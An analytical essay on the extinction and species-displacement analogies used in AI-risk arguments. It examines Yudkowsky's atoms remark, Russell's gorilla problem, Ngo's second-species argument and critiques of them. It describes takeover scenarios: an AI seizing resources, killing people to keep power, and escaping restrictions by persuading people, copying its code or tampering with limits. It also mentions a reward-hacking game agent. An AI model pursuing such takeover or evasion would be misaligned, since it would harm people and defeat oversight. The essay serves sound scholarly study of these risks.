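# Mass-extinction and species-displacement analogies in arguments about AI risk

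## What the analogies compare and what they are meant to show

Some philosophers, computer scientists and other writers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. To explain how, they often compare humanity with species that died out or lost ground when something new arrived. Their examples include the microbes that suffered when oxygen first built up in the atmosphere, and the many animals that declined as humans spread. They use these comparisons mostly to support the indifference claim, which is that a powerful AI need not be hostile to cause human extinction, because not caring about humans is enough.

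Those who make the indifference claim can grant that machines feel no hatred, but they deny that killing requires it. A factory owner who poisons a river, for example, usually has nothing against the people downstream. The claim is a reply to the common objection that machines have no reason to kill us because they lack the fear, envy and old injuries that make people hate each other.

This is a fairly modest claim. It removes one reason for feeling safe, but leaves open whether any AI will be powerful enough to kill everyone and whether such an AI would be indifferent. On the second question, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as saying that she does not believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, which says that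 arbitrarily high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini state it in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk. They also report a rejoinder from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that the thesis may be true of mere skill at finding means to ends, but that an AI able to threaten humanity would need a richer intelligence, one that includes reflecting on its own goals. Bales and his colleagues are not convinced, since many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection.

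In this debate, a superintelligence is an AI that is much better than humans at almost every cognitive task. It does not have to be conscious or have humanlike desires. Bales and colleagues explain that the skills that matter are those that help it gain power, such as spreading misinformation, developing weapons or making money on the stock market.

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its makers or humanity want. This can happen by accident, without the AI disliking the task it was given. Developers once trained a program to win a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning.

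Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. For example, an AI whose only goal was to prove theorems could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. The thesis covers a wide variety of goals but not every possible one, since an AI with the goal of doing nothing would have little use for money.

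### Oxygen, gorillas and atoms

The arguments about oxygen, gorillas and atoms rely on different reasoning, and different evidence would count against each, even though people can easily move from one to another in a single conversation.

Oxygen is the standard example of side-effect extinction, in which a species dies out because of changes that another organism or process makes for unrelated reasons. About 2.4 billion years ago, photosynthetic microbes that released oxygen as a waste product caused the Great Oxidation Event, the first lasting rise of oxygen in Earth's atmosphere. Any harm the oxygen did to other microbes was unplanned, and the microbes that released it were no more intelligent than any it harmed.

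Algal blooms are a smaller case, observable today. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, points out that blooms live on sunlight and materials from the surrounding ocean, and sometimes release toxins that harm other sea life and human swimmers. The paper then tells a story about an economic equivalent, in which automated companies in mining, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing come to trade mainly with each other, until together they can keep running with no human input. At first their products are cheap and life improves. Later their activity uses up farmland, drinking water and even atmospheric oxygen, and by then people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down easily. No AI in the story sets out to harm anyone, and the story doesn't require a single superintelligence.

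Gorillas illustrate species displacement, the decline or loss of one species after another takes over its resources, habitat or role. The "gorilla problem", named by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is the question of whether humans can keep control in a world with much more intelligent machines, given that gorillas did not keep it in a world with humans. The analogy rests on the difference in ability. Humans are weaker than gorillas, but they plan further ahead, make better tools and cooperate in far larger groups, so human decisions about logging, farming, hunting and nature reserves now largely determine how many gorillas there are. Gorillas have lost control over their own future but have not died out, so an argument that starts from gorillas needs a further premise to conclude that humans will go extinct.

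The third line of reasoning is about resources, and it needs no analogy at all. Its best-known form is a remark by the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that humans are made of atoms which an AI could use for something else. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. An AI has some final goal, and human survival is no part of that goal.
2. For most such goals, more matter and energy would help.
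3. Human bodies, and the land, water and air that keep people alive, consist of usable matter and energy. Humans might also get in the AI's way.
4. The AI is capable enough to take what it can use and to overcome resistance.
5. So it takes these things, and people die.

None of these steps involves animals. Bales and colleagues also make much the same argument without an animal comparison. They argue that AIs might disempower humans to limit interference with their goals, and might seize resources that humans rely on. Objections should therefore address the argument's premises. They report one from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who notes that safety will depend on the goals future AIs actually have, and that human intentions and training methods will probably constrain those goals. Even if matter and energy are useful for most conceivable goals, they might be of little use for the ones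 that developers end up producing.

The oxygen comparison and the argument about resources depend on different evidence. If geologists found that the rise of oxygen killed hardly anything, the comparison would be weaker, but the argument about resources would be just as strong as before. Good evidence that future AIs will have narrow, easily satisfied goals would weaken the argument about resources but not the oxygen comparison, because a large automated economy could still poison a river.

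### How an argument by analogy works

The oxygen and gorilla comparisons are arguments by analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, such arguments start from known similarities between one thing, the source, and another, the target. The source has some further feature, and the conclusion is that the target probably or plausibly has that feature too, or one like it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way about life on other planets. Like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons, so it was "not unreasonable to think" that they too had inhabitants.

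The source and target do not have to look alike. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are similar. It is no objection to the gorilla comparison, then, that a computer is nothing like an ape. The comparison concerns the relation between a more capable party and a less capable one. Laid out in full, it looks like this:

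| | Source: humans and gorillas | Target: a superintelligence and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Humans plan and cooperate far better than gorillas | A superintelligence would outdo humans at almost every cognitive task |
| Similarity | Humans use land that gorillas live on | The AI would use land, energy or materials that humans live on |
| Similarity | Few of the humans involved wanted gorillas to decline | The AI need not want humans to decline |
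| Difference | Gorillas did not design humans | Humans design, train and test AIs |
| Difference | Both parties are animals that evolved | Only humans are |
| Projected conclusion | The survival of gorillas depends on what humans do | The survival of humans would depend on what the AI does |

The right-hand column describes a future superintelligence, whereas Reid's planets already existed and astronomers could observe them. A superintelligence is more capable than humans by definition, but the claim that it would use the resources humans need to live is a prediction. Learning more about gorillas would do little to resolve a reader's doubts about that prediction.

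The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the "horizontal" relations in such a table, which match items across the two columns, from the "vertical" relations, which connect items within one column. Reid's argument is weak mainly in its vertical relations, since he gives little reason to think that having a moon or turning on an axis is what allows Earth to support life. In the gorilla analogy, the vertical question for the left-hand column is why gorillas lost control. If the cause was human intelligence, the conclusion carries over quite naturally to a more intelligent machine. If the main cause was instead a growing human population's need for food and farmland, the conclusion carries over only if AIs have a comparably large demand for resources, and the argument needs instrumental convergence, or something like it, to explain why they would.

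Arguments of this form vary widely in strength. As a strong example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes engineers who predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water flowing through pipes, which works because the same equations govern both. Darwin was far more cautious about his comparison between natural selection and the breeding of domestic animals, which he said, together with other evidence, made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree". Nobody has equations that cover both gorillas and superintelligences, so the species analogies are much closer in strength to Darwin's than to the engineers'.

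Calling an argument from analogy "plausible" can mean two things. John Stuart Mill held that every relevant resemblance adds to the probability of the conclusion. On another view, a good analogy shows only that an idea deserves further investigation, and gives it no particular probability. Someone who accepts the gorilla comparison in this weaker sense agrees that the possibility of losing control of AI should be taken seriously, but not necessarily that it is likely.

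### Illustration, existence proof and base rate

People also use the same comparison for different purposes. The least demanding is illustration, where the comparison only helps the audience picture an idea and does not have to be true. Writers on AI risk like to use the myth of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat, to show how a wish can go wrong when someone grants it literally.

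An existence proof is a case that shows that something can happen, without showing how often it does. It requires a real event, but one is enough. A single well-documented extinction caused as a side effect refutes the claim that species die out only when something is hostile to them, no matter how many other species survived. However, the proof covers only the kind of event that occurred. The extinction of a microbe species by oxygen shows that extinction can happen without hatred, but it does not show that software could cause one.

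In *Against most AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) distinguishes between showing that AI misalignment is possible and showing that it is plausible. One of his examples is a comparison passed on by Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, between developing AI and raising a lion cub or baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off its keeper's face when grown. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He accepts that the chimpanzee works well for showing that misalignment is logically possible, but he sees no strong reason to prefer either animal as a guide to how plausible it is.

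To say how likely an outcome is, a writer needs a reference class, the set of past cases taken to be similar enough to the new one to predict it. The base rate is the share of those cases that had the outcome, so a single vivid example, such as a gorilla or a golden retriever, can't provide one. If, to use invented numbers, 200 species came to share their territory with humans and 30 of them died out, the base rate of extinction would be 15 percent. The 200 would include species that have done well around people, such as rats, crows and dogs. The choice of class matters at least as much as the counting. The rate would be higher if the class included only large flightless birds on islands, and lower if it included only animals that humans breed.

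### Early comparisons, from Butler to Vinge

Comparisons between machines and rival species are older than electronic computers. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler (1863) predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. His machines have no "evil passions", and humans lose their position to them but do not die out. Butler expected people to become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and to be treated kindly because machines would still need humans to build and repair them. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. Two years later, in the same newspaper, he called it a mistake to "animalise" machines, which he now described as extra limbs of the human body. In *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC radio talk, Turing (1951) compared the danger from intelligent machines with the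 possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us. He observed that nobody worries about pigs and rats because their intelligence has hardly increased in the time we have lived with them, whereas the machines might arrive within a thousand years. In another talk from about the same time, he expected machines to take control eventually and cited Butler's novel *Erewhon*. The roboticist Hans Moravec was more optimistic about being replaced. In his paper *The Universal Robot*, from the early 1990s, the machines expand into space and leave humans on Earth in a kind of nature preserve. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was less optimistic. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He named physical extinction as one possible outcome but suggested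 that it might not be the most frightening one, and invited readers to think of the different ways people treat animals. He wrote very little about how an extinction would happen.

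## The argument that an AI could kill everyone without hating anyone

Vinge did not specify how a superhuman machine would bring about human extinction. Yudkowsky described one way in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). His remark about atoms comes from this chapter, but people rarely quote it as printed. The book has "The AI neither hates you, nor loves you", while the familiar version is "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". Both go on to say that the AI can use your atoms for something else. The familiar wording probably comes from a draft that Yudkowsky (2007) put online under a license allowing anyone to copy it unaltered. Many readers must have read the draft before the book, or instead of it.

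In the chapter, the sentence follows a story about molecular nanotechnology, tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule. An AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and pays or tricks somebody into mixing the vials they send. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones, and about a week later the AI can rearrange matter on a huge scale. Yudkowsky says that he made the story up and that a faster mind might find a better route. An AI with this power would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. It could rearrange the whole solar system to suit its goal, which would kill everyone unless it took care over how the changes affected living things.

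Yudkowsky was arguing against anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting humanlike qualities in nonhuman things. Early in the draft, he argues that people evolved to predict other people by imagining themselves in their place, and that they do the same with completely different kinds of minds. He gives the example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect from space carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never considered whether an insect would find a woman attractive. He also cites an experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, whose subjects said they believed that God could attend to many things at once. When the same subjects retold stories about God, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the stories told about a superintelligent computer and made the same mistake, though to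 a lesser degree.

The sentence about atoms corrects this habit by ruling out both hatred and fondness. Readers who expect an AI to resent its makers are picturing a mistreated person, and those who expect it to be fond of them are picturing a child. Ruling out fondness matters more to the argument, because an AI that felt no hatred might still be fond of us.

Yudkowsky kept using the idea but changed the wording. In 2016 he wrote about a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It doesn't hate you, he wrote, but leaving you alive would mean fewer paperclips. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, his 2023 essay for *Time*, rewords the earlier sentence by putting love before hate and replacing "but" with "and". The sentence supports his prediction that building a superhumanly smart AI would most likely kill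 everyone.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the case at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By then the argument also used analogies to animals. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Yudkowsky saying in an interview about the book that people who build a skyscraper over an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants. Unlike the AI in the argument about atoms, the builders have no use for what the ants are made of, and the ants die because of where they live.

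### Four premises

The argument about resources does not need nanotechnology, paperclips or ants. It comes down to four premises:

1. The AI's goals give human survival no weight.
2. More matter, energy or computing power would help it achieve those goals.
3. Humans occupy resources that it could use, or threaten its hold on them.
4. It can take those resources even if humans resist.

Together they imply that the AI takes the resources and people die.

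Premise 1 relies on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in a 2012 paper together with the instrumental convergence thesis. Orthogonality allows for a highly intelligent AI that gives human survival no weight, but equally for one devoted to human welfare. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) defends the wider argument against Müller and Cannon's charge that it uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. Even if this defence succeeds, orthogonality shows only that premise 1 is possible. Showing that it is likely requires evidence about how developers build AIs and what goals the AIs end up with.

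The philosopher Colin Allen made a related objection in a comment on a 2012 version of Yudkowsky's chapter. Yudkowsky had stressed how vast the space of possible minds is. Allen replied that engineers modify, test and refine designs they already have, rather than picking from that space at random. He added that the risks may differ a good deal depending on whether superhuman AI develops from self-driving cars or military robots. Allen's point means that the size of the space is little evidence of where developers will end up. Premise 1 could still be true, since a long process of refinement can go wrong.

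Premise 2 comes from instrumental convergence. So does half of premise 3, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to deal with people who might switch it off. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) states the idea in terms of decision theory and concludes that it contains "at least an element of truth". He adds that the idea may not predict much, because we cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it the most power without knowing more about its final goals.

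The rest of premise 3 is about physics. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, observes that living things store a great deal of energy. An AI could take that energy as well as the much larger supply in the sun, and if it enclosed the sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. Soares also gives a reason unrelated to energy, which is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another that could rival the first. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly distinguishes between people whom an AI kills to seize or keep power and people who die later because its industry makes the planet unlivable. An AI could have a motive to kill people for power even if human bodies and farmland were worthless to it.

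Neither the orthogonality thesis nor the instrumental convergence thesis supports premise 4. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of Bostrom's 2014 book, puts that premise in its own box, labeled "Superpower", separate from the boxes for the two theses. Someone can therefore accept both theses and still think that no AI will be in a position to take anything.

### When an AI would spare humans

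Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn the step from indifference to taking into mathematics. They divide a universe into regions, each of which can be in various states. An agent chooses actions for every region, some of which use up resources and some of which produce them. Its utility, a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's standards, is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region:

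U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ is the same for every state the region could be in, so that a city and a crater count equally. Suppose some plan for that region returns at least the resources it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch" and prove that adding such a plan never leaves the agent worse off if the plan draws only on resources the agent was not using elsewhere. That alone does not give the agent a reason to act, but it gains one when the extra resources would let it do something better in a region it does care about.

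Two things could stop such an agent from stripping the region where humans live of its resources. It might value the state of that region for its own sake, although Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that even this does not guarantee safety. Or extracting the resources might use up more than it would yield, as MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), makes explicit.

Both considerations fit into a decision rule. Let V be the value the AI places on leaving humans alive, with the resources they need to survive. Let C be the AI's net gain from taking those resources, which is what it could achieve with them minus what it would use up in taking them. The AI spares humans only if V is greater than C.

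V can include usefulness as well as concern. The page *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that an AI would keep humans around only if they were useful to it or it cared about them. It predicts that humans would stop being useful, because the AI could rearrange the same matter and energy into something more efficient.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose everything the AI could ever reach is worth a trillion units to it, and leaving humans alone normally means giving up a billionth of that, or 1,000 units.

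| Case | V | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concern for humans | 0 | 1,000 | Takes the resources |
| Concern worth one ten-billionth of the total | 100 | 1,000 | Takes the resources |
| Concern worth one millionth of the total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Spares humans |
| The same concern, but sparing humans adds 10 percentage points to the risk of losing everything to a rival AI | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000,000 | Takes the resources |
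| No concern, but the resources cost 200 units more to seize than they are worth | 0 | −200 | Leaves humans alone |

The third row is a problem for the claim that indifference is enough to kill everyone. The AI in that row cares about its main goal a million times as much as it cares about people, and in everyday English we would probably call it indifferent to us. It still spares us, because doing so takes very little away from its main goal. The claim therefore holds only if "indifference" means placing no value on people, or so little that even this small loss outweighs it.

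People disagree about how little an AI would give up by sparing humans. In a reply to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even tiny preferences could decide whether it did so. As the fourth row shows, that would not always be reassuring, because an AI that is at war, or still weak enough for humans to stop, may lose much more by sparing them than one that already controls the solar system.

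Soares wrote that his point about indifference is "not enough to carry the argument" that everyone will probably die, and that he also needs to argue that AIs are unlikely to care about us at all. He thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully.

### Caplan's reply

In 2016 Yudkowsky put the case to the economist Bryan Caplan as four statements and asked which he denied. Caplan answered each one on his blog and agreed with more than might be expected of a skeptic.

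On orthogonality, Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and found the rest too full of jargon to judge. The second statement was instrumental convergence, including the point that an AI gives up some paperclips by leaving you alive, and Caplan replied only "Agree." The third was that AIs might gain capability very rapidly or end up far ahead of everyone else. Caplan disagreed, at least in spirit. He thought the economist Robin Hanson had won a debate with Yudkowsky on this subject, and he complained that Yudkowsky committed himself to very little by saying "possibility" instead of giving a probability and a time frame. He added that he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities within that time. This counts somewhat against his view of the general pace of AI, but it doesn't show that one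 AI could suddenly get far ahead of all the others.

Caplan rejected the last statement, the conclusion that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. No creature, group or species is automatically nice, humans included, so the lack of a guarantee that AIs would be nice seemed to him a "flimsy reason to worry". He thought the argument needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found this plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and that scared him no more than the un-nice governments we already have. He was even a little less worried with AIs involved, because human error and passion have played a large part in nuclear politics.

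Caplan thus conceded the indifference claim but denied that Yudkowsky had made premise 1 likely or premise 4 plausible. A reader commented that accepting the second statement seems to imply that dangerous AIs would be easy to make by accident. That doesn't follow, because Caplan had agreed only about what a paperclip maximizer would do, not that anyone is likely to build one.

Yudkowsky's response was more useful. He agreed that only probabilities matter and asked which of three things Caplan believed: that a paperclip maximizer smarter than us would be harmless, that paperclip maximizers would never become much smarter than us, or that they are improbable unless a government deliberately makes them un-nice. Caplan's post suggests the third answer and perhaps some of the second, neither of which is an objection to the logic of the sentence about atoms.

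### Why simple models cannot test the argument

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask whether a theoretical model could test the argument, since nobody can safely test it by building a superintelligence. They take no position on whether the argument is right. They study a hypothesis they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, which holds that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. The name comes from Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

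Kovarik and colleagues' argument for the hypothesis resembles the four premises, but gives more detail on the first and last. People cannot fully specify what they value, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. An AI with the goal of maximizing the number of smiling humans might fill the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiles. Restrictions would also fail to contain a powerful enough AI. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could talk a person into acting for it, copy its code to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or find a method its makers had never thought of.

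To find out what a model would need, they start from a simpler dispute. Suppose someone argues that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stays still cannot test that argument, however accurate it is about everything else. In the same way, they work out five features that any model must have before it can tell us anything about the argument for extinction:

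| What the model needs | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Its makers built or chose it mainly as a reasonably accurate picture of the thing they are studying | Chess, when it serves as a metaphor for a war between medieval kingdoms |
| The things people care about are not basic building blocks of the model | A world with two actions, labeled "help" and "harm" |
| An AI could alter or dismantle almost anything in it | A virtual conference venue whose parts are inert |
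| Some outcomes stand for human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| The AI has some way around restrictions, such as using other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or exploiting something its designers did not foresee | A model of Earth inside the game *Minecraft* |

Researchers like toy problems because experts can find strategies for them and prove that those strategies are near-optimal, as they can for some variants of poker. Each feature in the table makes such proofs harder, which is why simple models lack these features. The real world has all five, and nobody can solve it. A model easy enough to solve may therefore be too simple for us to learn anything from, while experiments might require the increasingly powerful AIs that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that the risk, if there is one, could be invisible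 to current scientific methods.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of a universe divided into regions clearly illustrates what a resource-seeking agent would do with a region it is indifferent to. But the model assumes this indifference, so it cannot test whether attempts to specify human values tend to fail. It has only one decision-maker, whose goal is stored outside the universe, where nothing can tamper with it, and the general model does not identify any particular state as the death of all humans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their work confirms the earlier intuitions only as far as such simple models apply to reality.

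This difficulty should make people on both sides less confident, because a toy model in which the AI behaves well is no better as evidence than one in which it destroys everything. The difficulty applies to the argument as a whole, and Kovarik and colleagues allow that researchers might split the question into parts and study each with a manageable model. For example, researchers can begin to use existing AIs to study whether training leaves an AI with some slight concern for people, although the answer might change as AIs become more capable. The hypothesis also concerns goals pursued to the extreme, and leaves open how much optimization would be lethal and whether any real AI could manage that much.

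### What a comparison with other species could add

If the four premises are true, so is the conclusion, and comparisons with gorillas, ants or microbes make it no more certain. The comparisons can still help people understand the argument, and they counter the objection that killing on such a scale takes malice by giving examples of it happening without malice. They also give some support to premise 3 by showing that two kinds of creature can come into conflict over land or energy without any hostility between them.

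A comparison cannot make up for a false premise. The AI in the third row of the first table values human survival at a million units. That number depends on how developers trained the AI, and what humans have done to gorillas is not evidence about it. A gap in ability is not enough to conclude that the stronger party will destroy the weaker one, because the argument also needs a premise about the stronger party's motive.

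Yudkowsky himself named this mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, after the argument that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. His chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic also lists three families of "unreliable metaphors" for what an AI could do: comparisons to human geniuses, to future civilizations, and between species. He thought the comparison between species was probably the closest of the three, because a wolf cannot understand how a gun works or what goes into making one. But he found it a poor basis for detailed stories, and the main advice he drew from it was to get the AI's goals right.

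Comparisons may be more useful when a premise is uncertain than when it is false. A reader unsure whether an AI would leave humans enough to live on might reasonably want to know how often powerful newcomers have left enough for the species already there. But that would be an argument from a base rate rather than from any single comparison.

The oxygen comparison does not fix the argument either, because premises 1 and 2 are about goals and microbes have none. At most, it illustrates another way people could die, perhaps through an automated economy.

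## The argument from how humans treat other species

Comparisons with animals bear mainly on the fourth premise of the argument about resources, that an AI could take what it wanted even if people resisted. No machine has ever overpowered humanity, so there is no direct example to support this premise. The closest example is the power humans have gained over other animals, which most people attribute to the human mind.

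In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. Humans largely decide what happens to other large animals, including whether they survive.
2. They can do so mainly because of their cognitive abilities, such as planning, cooperating, inventing tools and learning from one another.
3. A superintelligence would be much better than humans at all of these.
4. So a superintelligence could decide what happens to humans, unless they had found a way to prevent it.

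This version is strong because it relies only on claims about what a superintelligence could do, not what it would want. Someone who expects AIs to be kind can accept every step, but then has to accept that human survival would depend on that kindness.

The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell responds in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article based on his book *Human Compatible*. He says chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning we could not call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive "only because we deign to allow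 it".

### Russell's gorilla problem

Russell named the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible*, in a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes at length. He writes that people feel queasy at the thought of anything more intelligent than themselves, whether a robot or an alien, because they understand that their intelligence gives them control over other species. About ten million years ago, he continues, the ancestors of gorillas "created (accidentally, to be sure)" the lineage that led to humans. Russell thinks gorillas would have a very negative opinion of this if they could tell us, since their species has essentially no future beyond what we allow it. He fears that humans could lose their "supremacy and autonomy" in the same way.

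The word "created" overstates the likeness between gorillas and AI developers. The ancestors Russell has in mind were equally the ancestors of humans, and the two lineages split without either making the other. The argument does not depend on this, however, because gorillas would be in the same position today if humans had arrived from another continent.

Russell's question also covers two different losses, that of supremacy and that of autonomy. A group can lose its supremacy and still run its own affairs, as many small countries do next to large ones. Gorillas have lost supremacy completely, but in well-protected forests they still live much as they did before.

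Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that our intelligence gives us power over the world and other species, and that we will build systems with superhuman intelligence. He concludes that we therefore face the problem of keeping power, forever, over things far more powerful than we are. By "power" he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. This comparison also does not explain why the machine's objectives would conflict with ours.

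Russell traces the risk to engineering. Developers usually give a machine a fixed objective, and he thinks they are very unlikely to specify what people want completely and correctly. He compares them to someone granted three wishes by a genie, who always needs the third to undo the first two. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Gorillas never had this option, and Russell presents their situation as one humans can still avoid.

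*Book Review*, a post about *Human Compatible* on the blog Slate Star Codex, praises Russell for defending a much weaker claim than Bostrom did. According to the review, Russell argues only that AIs will at some point become smarter than humans if technology keeps advancing, and that maybe we should worry about this. He does not assume a sudden leap in AI ability or swarms of tiny robots. The reviewer thinks people have to "bend over backwards" to find counterarguments. That seems fair for a claim this modest, but an argument for human extinction has to claim much more, which gives critics more to object to.

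### Ngo's second species argument

Others make the comparison without naming any animal. In 2014 *The Economist* ended its review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* by saying that introducing a "second intelligent species" to Earth deserved hard thinking. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo calls this the "second species" argument and notes that Russell's gorilla problem is another name for it. He observes that humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. He argues that AIs will eventually be better than humans at the tasks this control depends on, and that if they do not want to obey humans, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

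He found this version plausible but too vague, and replaced it with four claims. He argues that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of them will come true:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned and will conflict with human goals.
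4. The AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo's conclusion, like Russell's, is about control. Ngo worries that humans would lose the ability to create a worthwhile future, which could happen with or without their extinction.

This version no longer contains much about animals. The remaining comparison mostly supports claim 4, since the human case shows that superior intelligence, technology and coordination can lead to control. In his conclusion, Ngo says that human history is the main reason to expect very intelligent AI to be a major event. He adds that human success required a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence.

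This addition complicates the comparison because humans got that drive from evolution, while claim 2 requires AIs to get something like it from another source. Ngo suggests that many training environments reward goal-directed behavior, and that some of the resulting goals will grow in scope when the AI meets new situations. This hypothesis about machine learning is not drawn from human history. Ngo also admits that his arguments about AI goals may rely too much on anthropomorphism, though he does not see how to reason about generally intelligent systems without any.

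Ngo ranks the four claims by his confidence in them, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. He is most confident in claim 1, then claim 4, then claim 3, and least confident in claim 2. He gives no probabilities, but some invented ones that fit his ranking show how the argument behaves:

| Claim | Probability if the earlier claims are true | Probability that all claims so far are true |
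|---|---|---|
| 1. Much more intelligent AIs | 95% | 95% |
| 2. Agents with large-scale goals | 60% | 57% |
| 3. Misaligned goals | 70% | 40% |
| 4. Control of humanity's future | 80% | 32% |

Someone with these numbers thinks each claim is more likely than not, but gives the whole story a 32 percent chance. If a perfect analogy with other species convinced them that claim 4 was certain, the total would rise to only 40 percent. For anyone who shares Ngo's ranking, the comparison supports a claim they already thought fairly likely and does little to support the one they doubt most.

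Even so, 32 percent would be an alarming chance of losing control of the future, and Ngo thinks people can take the argument seriously without being convinced by it. He borrows Russell's example of humanity receiving a message that aliens will land within the next century. We might doubt that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, and still put a lot of effort into preparing for them. But Ngo warns against applying this reasoning to probabilities far below 1 percent. If the risk were that small, he thinks, there would probably be some basic confusion in the arguments to clear up first.

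### Is intelligence what gives humans control?

The strongest version of the argument depends heavily on step 2, the explanation of human power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, considers the version in which chimpanzees should think twice before building humans. He calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight" and gives several reservations.

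Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, so a large gap in intelligence is not enough to give one species control over another.

A defender could reply that control comes only above some threshold. Humans add to what earlier generations learned, so their technology improves over centuries, while chimpanzees do this very little if at all. This reasonably answers the point about mice, but it weakens the comparison, because gorillas are below the threshold while humans and a superintelligence would both be above it. At least early on, people can study an AI, pass laws about it and build weapons against it, none of which gorillas can do to humans. People can also use other AIs to help. So the gorillas' helplessness may be a poor guide to how helpless humans would be.

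Carlsmith also points out that human control over other species has limits. People have been trying to get rid of rats for centuries, for example, but most cities still have them. Gorillas are unusually easy to control because they are large, few in number and slow to breed.

He is also unsure that "intelligence" is the best explanation for the control humans do have. A single human with no education and no help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The most powerful human actors are groups such as countries and companies, with technology that no one person could have invented. The Transpolitica page likewise lists cunning as only one of three reasons people are not overwhelmed by gorillas, elephants and tigers, along with technology and strength of numbers.

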